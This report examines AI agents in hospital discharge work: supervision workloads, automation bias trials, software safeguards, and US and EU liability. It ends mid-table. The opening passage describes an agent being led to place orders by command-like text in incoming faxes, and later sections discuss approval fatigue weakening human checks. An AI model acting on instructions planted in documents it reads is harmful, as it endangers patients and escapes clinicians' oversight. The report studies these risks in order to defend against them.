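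The closest healthcare evidence on this risk comes from the British medication study. In 42 patients, the model acted before gathering the information it needed, sometimes relying on old entries without checking that they were still current. But those entries were coded data rather than sentences written as commands, so the study doesn't measure this risk directly.

If an agent acted on a fax, staff would see an order and a document that supports it. As with errors copied from old notes, checking the citation wouldn't help, because the fax and the order would match. The reviewer would have to find out who requested the change, whether that person had the authority to make it, and whether the request still applies.

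Software can make those questions easier to answer by recording which staff member's request led to each action. If the only basis for an order is text in an incoming document, fixed code can hold the order until a clinician confirms it. Telling the agent to ignore commands in documents may help, but models don't always follow instructions. It is safer to have a separate agent with no write access read and sort the faxes, so that only a person can place an order based on a fax.

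## Can clinicians supervise an agent's work?

Clinicians can supervise an agent if they have only a few important actions to check and enough time to check them. Approving everything an agent does could take more than half a working day, and people who approve hundreds of correct actions tend to stop looking closely. In experiments, doctors often followed wrong advice from AI, even after taking a course on how such systems fail.

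A hospital can arrange supervision in four main ways. A clinician can approve every action, approve only the risky ones, step in when the agent requests help, or review a sample of actions afterwards.

### The reviewer's day

Suppose an agent prepares 30 patients for discharge in a day and takes 15 actions for each, such as ordering a test or booking a visit. If a clinician needs 40 seconds to check an action, approving them all takes five hours:

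30 × 15 × 40 s = 18,000 s = 5 h

Suppose also that 2% of the 450 actions, or nine, are wrong. The table is based on the assumption that a fifth of the actions are risky and that the agent asks for help with one in ten.

| Arrangement | Checks per day | Reviewer's time | Wrong actions the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 450 | 5 hours | All 9 |
| Approve risky actions only | 90 | 1 hour | About 2, if errors are equally common in all actions |
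| Agent asks for help | 45 | 30 minutes | Anywhere from none to 9 |
| Review 50 actions afterwards | 50 | 33 minutes | About 1, after it has taken effect |

Approving every action is the only arrangement in which a person sees all nine errors in time to stop them. But it misses omissions, because they never come up for approval.

Whether five hours is too much depends on how long the work would take by hand. Epic's assistant saved Ochsner about three minutes for each rescheduled appointment, so a 40-second check would use a little over a fifth of the time saved. For a task that takes 30 seconds by hand, the check would take longer than doing the work.

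Text takes longer to check than a booking. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from conversations. At that rate, 30 notes would take two and a quarter hours. For replies to patients' messages, TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing could offset. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The drafts often created more editing work than they saved, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (2026). The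 Dartmouth result was estimated from how far the drafts differed from what doctors write, whereas the NYU time saving was measured.

If clinicians approve only risky actions, they have time to check each one properly. Ninety checks at two minutes each take three hours, and two minutes is long enough for a pharmacist to open the original prescription. The difficulty is deciding which actions count as risky. In the heart-failure patient's case, the agent's most dangerous action was closing an oxygen task, which looks like routine administration. Moving an appointment may harm a patient whose infusion depends on it, even though the same change is harmless for a routine check-up. The list of risky actions therefore has to account for the patient as well as the type of action, and fixed code should apply it, because an agent that has misread the chart may also misjudge the risk.

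### Letting the agent ask for help

An agent would need very little supervision if it asked for help only when it was about to make a mistake, but a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when that is. Every plan that failed Planner–Auditor's check had a high confidence score.

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a better signal in November. In simulated consultations based on past cases, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, took a history, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis. When the researchers had it report the probability that it was right, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so they couldn't use the score to separate the safer half from the rest.

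The method hides the model's reasoning and diagnosis, then shows the same model only the evidence it collected. The model rates how sufficient that evidence is for a diagnosis on a five-level scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The software reads the probability the model gives to each level, corrects for the model's bias toward certain levels when it has no evidence, and averages the levels, weighted by the corrected probabilities.

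The model correctly diagnosed 84% of 551 cases of common acute conditions. In the half with the highest scores, it was right in 273 of 276 cases, so it made 85 of its 88 mistakes in the other half. A clinician reviewing that half would find an error in almost one case out of three, which is often enough to keep them alert.

The same method did less well elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues let the agent act alone on the higher-scoring half of cases only if the Wilson lower bound on its accuracy there, a cautious estimate that allows for chance, was at least 95%. In 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, 290 of the top 300 diagnoses were right (96.7%), but the lower bound works out at about 94.5%. The protocol therefore required five repeated consultations per case, and a clinician took any case in which the five didn't reach a consensus. In a set covering many specialties, the model was right only 48%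 of the time, and the protocol sent every case to a clinician.

A hospital would therefore have to test an agent's requests for help separately in each department. Repeating a diagnosis doesn't help if a scan result is missing from the record, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time. A larger model would make fewer mistakes, but Qiu and colleagues chose one that a hospital could run on its own computers. They also tested only diagnoses, not bookings or orders.

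### Checking a sample afterwards

If a share e of actions is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, reviewers who check a sample of 50 and recognize every error they see will find at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). If they recognize only half the errors, the chance falls to about 40%. Even reviewers who recognize every error would need to check 149 actions to have a 95% chance of finding one. If an error occurs once in 1,000 actions, a sample of 50 would include one only about 5% of the time.

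Checking a sample of the agent's completed actions can't protect the patients involved, because the actions have already taken effect. Sampling is better for finding patterns. After 20 days of checking 50 actions a day, the reviewer would have seen about 20 errors, which may be enough to show, for example, that half involve the same oxygen supplier.

Real reviews have been similar in size. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot of an AI scribe in 2024, in which physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7%) for omissions, hallucinations and other errors. The software should choose the sample at random, because doctors who choose which drafts to review, as they did in the Stanford discharge pilot, may skip the worst ones.

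### Approving a plan and checking its steps

A clinician can sign off once, on a finished plan, or at each step along the way, and these find different mistakes.

Clinicians can see how the parts of a plan fit together once it is finished. A nurse reading the whole plan for the heart-failure patient could notice that the blood test is due before the new dose starts, or that nobody has arranged a ride. But if the agent relied on last winter's note about home oxygen, every part of the plan leaves oxygen out, and the plan looks sound because its parts agree.

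Checking each step could stop that mistake before anything else depends on it. But the agent made the mistake when it drew a conclusion from a note, so a system that requires approval only for changes to the record would not have paused there. The PhysicianBench agent that mistook one form of adrenal insufficiency for another also made its error between a search and an order.

Approval of a plan can also go out of date. If a nurse approves the plan at 10 a.m. and the oxygen supplier cancels at 2 p.m., the agent makes a new plan that nobody has approved.

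One solution is for the agent to list the few facts its plan depends on, with their dates and sources, before it requests approval. A nurse who reads "Oxygen at home, from a note in January" can question it in seconds. The hospital would require a new approval whenever one of those facts changes, and before the agent changes a drug or cancels a service.

The nurse needs a way to correct the plan as well as reject it. Amazon's software for building agents has two kinds of human check, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In one, a person approves or refuses the proposed action. In the other, the agent returns control to the person, who can change the details or add information before the agent acts. The second suits discharge better, because the nurse may know something that isn't in the chart.

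### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

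The group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than 14 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

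*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer, with its sources, from an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

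The sources made the doctors harder to mislead in some cases and easier in others. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The difference is very large, although the groups are small and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the second group may have contained harder questions.

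Time pressure may make the errors caused by bad AI advice larger, but not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In about 7% of the 560 assessments with AI, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one after bad advice. Time pressure did not change that share, but the pathologists' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed.

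Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Twelve of the 40 later suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

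At least one trial in live care found no sign that doctors were copying AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, software did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment, because the researchers didn't plant any.

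In a randomized experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Many approval screens require this extra effort, because a clinician can approve an order with one click but must open the chart to change it.

### What NYU Langone does

NYU Langone became concerned about automation bias after Small and colleagues found that residents left more confabulations in AI-drafted summaries than in those written by clinicians. Small said in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) that users need to know AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct."

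The hospital now links every fact in a draft to the note it came from. It also considers education and real-time decision support priorities. It plans a randomized trial that will turn the tool on for only some clinicians, then compare the two groups on the quality of their notes and the time they take.

The links should help doctors catch invented facts. They can't reveal an omission or an error in the original note, and the results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors could be more likely to accept a wrong statement when a source seems to support it. NYU's links are easier to check than CORA's, which led to textbooks, guidelines and case reports, because a doctor can ​see whether a patient's note contains a statement more easily than judge whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis.

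Education alone is unlikely to be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had already had 20 hours of it. The evidence for decision support is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three language models from other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Those models may also be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would have made themselves.

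### Rare errors

Reviewers face a harder task in a hospital than in these experiments, where up to half of the cases contained errors. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, someone who reviews 450 actions a day would see an error about once every two days. Few people would keep reading closely when errors are that rare. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that human review relies on reviewers being effective and consistent, which isn't always true.

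A more accurate agent therefore may not make patients safer. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of these errors, so uncaught errors make up 0.4% of all actions. A new model then halves the error rate to 1%. If the reviewer, who now sees half as many errors, catches only 60% of them, uncaught errors still make up 0.4% of all actions.

Staff also lose skills they stop using. A case manager who no longer calls oxygen suppliers will eventually not know which one delivers on a Friday evening, and needs to know that to question the agent's choice. Subramanian and Rosner worry that doctors who edit AI-drafted discharge summaries for long enough may begin to write like the AI and repeat its errors.

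*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to detect and slow this decline. Software can track whether a reviewer's acceptance rate changes with fatigue, and whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. Staff can rotate between work with and without AI. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from the approval, so a manager who needs an empty bed shouldn't approve the agent's discharge plan.

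A hospital could also measure a reviewer's attention directly by adding known errors to the queue, with code that stops them from taking effect. The share the reviewer catches would show how far to trust their other approvals, and the planted errors would give the reviewer something to find.

### Interviews with developers, implementers and users

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States for 45 to 60 minutes each between August and December 2025. They included developers, clinicians and researchers who introduce AI into hospitals, and users.

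The participants did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers described it in terms of planning, memory and tools. People closer to patient care meant something narrower, such as automating a workflow with fixed steps, and one said that most current systems shouldn't be called agentic because they do only one task. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" and joked that whatever the technology can't do this year is promised for next year.

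They agreed much more about supervision. Nearly all said that the systems in use need constant human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One described current systems as "0% autonomous," adding that "there's always a physician in the loop." The head of a startup said that if AI wrote patient histories into permanent records with no human check, terrible mistakes would be certain because so many patients would be involved. Participants cited liability as well as accuracy. One said that a surgeon may not trust a tool because surgeons remain "on the hook" for the result.

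The participants thought agents worked best in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorization, where they considered errors less harmful. However, an agent that only fills in the many forms needed to order a wheelchair leaves most of the coordination among nurses, doctors and administrators undone. Participants considered autonomous diagnosis and emergency treatment not feasible. One said the same error rate might be acceptable in primary care, where a later visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room.

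They also said that nobody knows which measurements matter. One said that checking the output is "probably a bigger bottleneck than" producing it.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that companies sell systems as autonomous when they actually work as closely supervised assistants. They want regulators to require companies to disclose how much autonomy a product is designed to have and how that compares with its marketing. They also advise developers to build limits into the software rather than rely on policy, keep the system's reasoning readable, and begin with low-stakes administrative work.

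The sample was small and leaned toward academic and technical people. Only two participants are listed as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, and there were no regulators, hospital administrators or patients. The paper also says that autonomy is decreasing as the marketing grows, but interviews from a single period can't show a trend. By late 2026 the "0%" figure was out of date for scheduling, where agents book visits without an employee's approval. Most importantly, the researchers did not watch anyone supervise an agent, so the interviews show that people sign off on the output but not how carefully they read it.

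### Does review cancel the benefit?

Besides the five hours, a stronger argument against reviewing everything is that review can make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August essay in JAMA in which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make this argument. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better. One reason is that experts tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

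The argument depends on three quantities. If e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly changes, the error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of the errors. If the reviewer also changes 2% of the correct actions to wrong ones, the error rate rises to about 3%. If the reviewer does this to only 0.5% of the correct actions, the error rate falls to about 1.5%. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time, even a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of the correct actions cuts the error rate to about 16%.

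The dermatology study partly supports the essay. The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who saw those answers were right in 82.6%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomized trials in which doctors working with AI did better on some measures than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

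Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. All four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In such tests, the doctor and the AI usually work from the same information, but on a ward the nurse can ask the patient whether she still has oxygen at home, and the agent's chart may not contain the answer. No study has shown that an agent working alone arranges discharges better than staff do, so the argument's condition has not been met for that task.

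The American College of Physicians is among those who consider review essential, and holds that AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them. According to *For the record*, review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can also be quick. One participant in the interview study described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut a clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, with the clinician still reviewing the settings.

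The best reply to this position is that a required signature doesn't guarantee a review. According to the Singapore Consensus, Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a main weakness of human checks. People get used to the prompts and approve them without reading. The hospital then wrongly believes it has a safeguard, and the clinician who approved the action may take the blame. ICT&Health's *Healthcare needs AI agents but fears losing control* (2026) adds that people in healthcare are often more comfortable with familiar human error than with unfamiliar machine error, which can lead hospitals to compare agents with perfection instead of with their current staff.

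On this evidence, hospitals should review fewer actions and spend more time on each. Routine bookings that staff can easily reverse don't each need a signature, and hospitals can check a random sample for errors. An agent should wait for approval from someone who knows the patient before stopping a drug, sending the patient home or telling an insurer that a treatment is unnecessary.

### Limits built into the software

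Good software reduces the number of mistakes a person has to catch. The most reliable way to do this is to limit the agent's permissions, because an agent can't misuse a function it doesn't have. An agent that looks for an oxygen supplier needs to message suppliers and create an oxygen request for one patient, but it doesn't need to change drugs, close tasks or open other charts. Its access can end when the patient leaves. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that can choose only from a predefined set of options.

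Software should check each action the agent proposes against fixed rules before a clinician reviews it. These checks can reject a dose outside the safe range or a booking on a day when the clinic is closed, and they work the same way on the 450th action as on the first. Clinicians can then spend their time on questions that fixed rules can't settle, such as whether the patient wants the treatment.

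When an action is hard to undo, such as sending a message to a patient or a request to an insurer, the agent can prepare it and the software can hold it until someone approves. If nobody responds, the software should send it to a second named person and never approve it automatically. Delays can also cause harm, and an oxygen order that waits until Monday can do as much harm as a wrong one. Hospitals should therefore set the time limit for approval based on the patient's needs.

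Logs have to be short enough to read. At PhysicianBench's average of 27 tool calls per task, one task a day for each of 30 patients would produce 810 log entries a day. A useful log would start with what the agent changed, what evidence it used and what it failed to find, and keep the rest for investigations. Decision2Care records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, so doctors can retrace a missed diagnosis step by step. Its developers tested it on past cases and say they still need to study how clinicians would use the record and how much reviewing it would cost.

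Finally, staff need a safe way to stop the agent, because simply switching it off can leave a task half done. If a nurse stops the agent after it has canceled an order with one oxygen supplier but before it has ordered from another, the patient has no oxygen order. A stop function should therefore block new actions, cancel queued ones, and give a named person a list of every task the agent left unfinished. The ward also needs enough people who can still do those tasks by hand.

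## Who is accountable when an agent's plan harms a patient?

In the United States, a patient harmed by an agent's plan would most likely sue the doctor who signed it and the hospital where the doctor works. Suing the companies behind the software is possible but harder. In the European Union, a product liability directive makes such suits easier for software placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

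Most of these rules predate AI agents in hospitals, so lawyers have to apply them by analogy. Who is held accountable depends on what each party knew and controlled, and on whether anyone can prove what the agent did.

### One missing blood test

Suppose the heart-failure patient goes home on Friday with her oxygen in place and a higher dose of her diuretic. She still needs a blood test a week later to check her potassium. The agent books a clinic visit for the following Friday, and the booking template includes the words "labs at visit." The agent takes this to mean that someone has arranged the test, so it doesn't order it, but the clinic draws blood only if there is an order.

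The finished plan lists "clinic visit with labs, Friday," and a doctor signs it along with 29 others that day. Nobody draws the patient's blood at the visit. Three days later her potassium is so low that her heart goes into a dangerous rhythm, and she spends two weeks in intensive care.

| Party | Knew | Controlled | Promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing doctor | That the new dose called for a blood test, but not that the order was missing | The signature, and the power to order the test | Competent care |
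| Hospital | How its clinic handles lab orders, and how many plans each doctor signs | The choice of agent, its permissions, the booking template and staffing | Safe care to the patient, and often clinician review to the vendor |
| EHR vendor | That booking text and lab orders are separate entries | The interfaces, the order screens and the EHR's log | That the software works as documented |
| Agent's builder | How often the agent left out steps in testing | The instructions, tools and built-in checks | Whatever its contract and marketing state |
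| Model developer | The model's general weaknesses, but nothing about this clinic | Training and updates | Usually very little about medical use |

One organization can fill several of these roles. A hospital can build its own agent in Epic's Agent Factory, for example, and Epic then supplies both the EHR and the platform.

The doctor could have prevented the harm in seconds, but the hospital was best placed to know that its template was misleading. Either the hospital or the builder could have added a line of code to flag any new diuretic dose without a blood test.

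### The doctor

To win a negligence case, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. Raising a diuretic dose without making sure someone checks the patient's potassium probably falls below that standard. Blaming the agent is a weak defense, because the doctor was responsible for the treatment.

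The doctor could reply that any reasonable colleague would have read "clinic visit with labs" the same way. That argument might succeed, though expert witnesses would disagree about it. Causation is also uncertain, because the patient's potassium might still have been normal on the day of the visit. In many states she must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If it had only a 40% chance of doing so, she would get nothing in those states, although some others compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

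US malpractice law holds doctors liable for careless decisions, not for every bad outcome, so a doctor who had a good reason to reject an agent's advice has a defense. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which doctors take the blame whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice. This fairly describes the pressure doctors feel but overstates their legal risk. The standard may also change if most hospitals come to use agents that catch missing tests, because a doctor who works without one could then look careless.

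### The hospital

American hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, and often for that of independent doctors whom patients reasonably take for hospital staff. Many states also hold hospitals directly liable for unsafe systems and poor supervision, a doctrine that goes back to the 1965 Illinois case *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*. This direct claim may be the patient's strongest, because the hospital chose the agent, wrote the template and gave one doctor 30 plans to sign.

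A hospital can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Software has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer to a customer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

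Whether the hospital should have added the missing check is partly a question of cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose the agent omits a needed blood test in one discharge out of 500, and one omission in 50 leads to a loss of $300,000. The expected loss is then $12 per discharge (300,000 ÷ 25,000). An automatic check that costs a few cents per discharge is worthwhile, but five more minutes of a doctor's time, at $180 an hour, would cost $15, which is more than the expected loss. Courts rarely do this arithmetic openly, and malpractice cases usually depend on professional custom. But the formula shows why a hospital would be in a weak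 position if it relied only on signatures when a cheap automatic check was available.

### The software companies

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective design or an inadequate warning. American courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product, because it is intangible and companies often supply it as a service, but that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, treating its app as a product for the claims about its design.

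An earlier case, *Lowe v. Cerner*, is closer to the missing blood test. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and her family argued that a badly designed order screen in the hospital's EHR had kept staff from providing the continuous oxygen monitoring her surgeon intended. A trial court ruled for the EHR vendor, but a federal appeals court revived the case in 2022. So an EHR vendor can face a claim even when a clinician entered the order.

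The doctor's signature on the agent's plan will still help the companies. Makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient, and a software company could argue for the same rule. It could also argue that the doctor's approval, not the agent's omission, caused the harm. The model developer is the hardest to hold liable because it supplied a general-purpose component, and a component's maker is normally liable only if the component was defective or the maker helped design the finished product.

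### What contracts change

Contracts determine which company ultimately pays. Software vendors commonly disclaim warranties, cap their liability at about a year's fees, and state that clinicians are responsible for checking the output. The patient never signed the contract, so the cap doesn't limit what she can claim. But if a court awards her $2 million against the hospital and the vendor's liability is capped at $300,000, the hospital bears the other $1.7 million, even if the vendor's mistake caused the whole loss.

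If the contract requires clinicians to review all output, a hospital that sensibly reviews only risky actions and samples the rest may be breaking it, and could lose whatever protection the vendor offered. The hospital should negotiate the clause to match how its staff will work. It should also ask for notice before the model changes, access to the agent's logs, and a higher cap on liability for injuries to patients. A system of 69 hospitals may get these terms, but a small rural hospital probably won't.

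### When the FDA treats the software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
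2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

A separate exclusion covers software "for administrative support of a health care facility," according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A single discharge agent can therefore perform some functions that are devices and others that are not. The table applies the rules to the heart-failure patient:

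| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books the clinic visit | Not a device | Administrative support |
| Gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions for the doctor's discharge papers | Not a device, if it meets criterion 4 | Close to one of the FDA's own examples |
| Reminds the doctor to order the blood test | Not a device, if it meets criterion 4 | The FDA gives a similar example for diabetes tests |
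| Uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict another heart-failure admission | Device | The FDA names this function |
| Advises the patient herself about her treatment | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules | The exclusion covers only advice to professionals |
| Orders the blood test without approval | Unclear | No professional receives a recommendation to review |

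Device status also affects lawsuits. FDA premarket approval, the strictest route, blocks many claims under state law, but the more common clearance route usually doesn't. A company whose agent isn't a device avoids FDA review but doesn't get that protection from lawsuits.

### Independent review when software acts

The FDA recommends that software meet criterion 4 by describing in plain language how it reaches its recommendations and how developers tested it. The software should also identify the patient information it used and point out anything missing. The agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because a clinician with no time to think is unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation.

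An agent that prepares an order and waits for sign-off could meet this standard. If the plan had read "labs: assumed from the clinic's booking template, no order found," the doctor would have had the information needed to catch the mistake. An agent that places the order first and shows its reasons later does not meet the standard, because the doctor no longer has a decision to make. None of the FDA's examples of exempt software places an order by itself. Even outside the exclusion, though, such software is a device only if it has a medical purpose.

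The criterion is weak here because it concerns what the software is intended to enable, not what happens on the ward, and the FDA's examples assume that the professional has enough time and training. A product could therefore qualify even if its users sign 30 plans a day without reading them. The criterion also handles omissions poorly, because users can't review the basis for a recommendation the software never made. The FDA recognizes this danger in its description of automation bias, which includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, as happened to this doctor.

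The FDA began to consider agents directly in August 2026, in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), some agents may be devices and others not, but the FDA does not explain how to tell them apart. Formal guidance could take years. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked the public whether multi-step action, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight. The comment period closed on October 19.

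The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An output that tells a patient what to do still counts as an instruction if it adds "talk to your doctor."

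The blood test is easy to misjudge on such a scale. Ordering one looks almost harmless, since an unnecessary test means only a needle stick, but the patient in this case ended up in intensive care because a test was missing. The rating therefore needs to cover what the agent might leave out.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model, so the device's maker would have to answer for a component it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. To help, the agency suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially describe their models, including whether audit logs are available and whether they commit to giving notice of updates. Developers have little incentive to volunteer this unless their customers insist.

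### The European Union

Under the new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product whether a company installs it at the hospital or supplies it online. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Several provisions matter for agents:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses.
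- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from updates, or from a lack of safety updates, while the software is under its control.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

The patient could argue that an agent that treats booking text as a lab order isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The builder would blame the hospital's template. If both the agent and the template contributed to the harm, she could generally recover the full amount from the builder, which could then claim against the hospital. The directive doesn't cover careless medical care, so her claims against the doctor and the hospital would remain under national law. But a hospital that substantially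 modifies an agent may become liable as a manufacturer.

Products on the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Two hospitals using almost the same agent could therefore face different rules for years.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before any harm occurs. For high-risk systems, the provider must design the software so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The hospital, which the act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A doctor who can't slow the queue of plans or change the template arguably doesn't have enough authority. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

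These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date covers AI in medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Hospitals' duty to train staff is also weaker, because they must now support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

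Industry groups lobbied for medical devices to follow only their own sector's rules, but legislators refused. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI-enabled devices therefore count as high-risk, except for a narrow group whose makers can certify them without an outside assessor. An agent that recommends treatment would probably be high-risk, while one that only books visits probably would not. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or "service efficiency." The builder of a discharge agent has a reason to describe its product that way, but the description wouldn't help if the agent is itself a medical device, because that is a separate ground for classifying it as high-risk.

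Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. But for nearly 20 months, patients can't use breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties to establish this presumption, because those duties won't yet apply to medical devices.

### Who did what, according to the log

Claims about who is accountable depend on evidence. US privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patients' data, and EHRs log who opened or changed a chart and when. These logs are designed on the assumption that each user is a person. If an agent books a visit through a doctor's account, the log may show that the doctor booked it. OpenAI describes a set-up for Epic in which users link their own accounts, which could create this problem unless the EHR also records the connected application.

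| Question | Ordinary EHR log | Agent's run log, if someone kept it |
|---|---|---|
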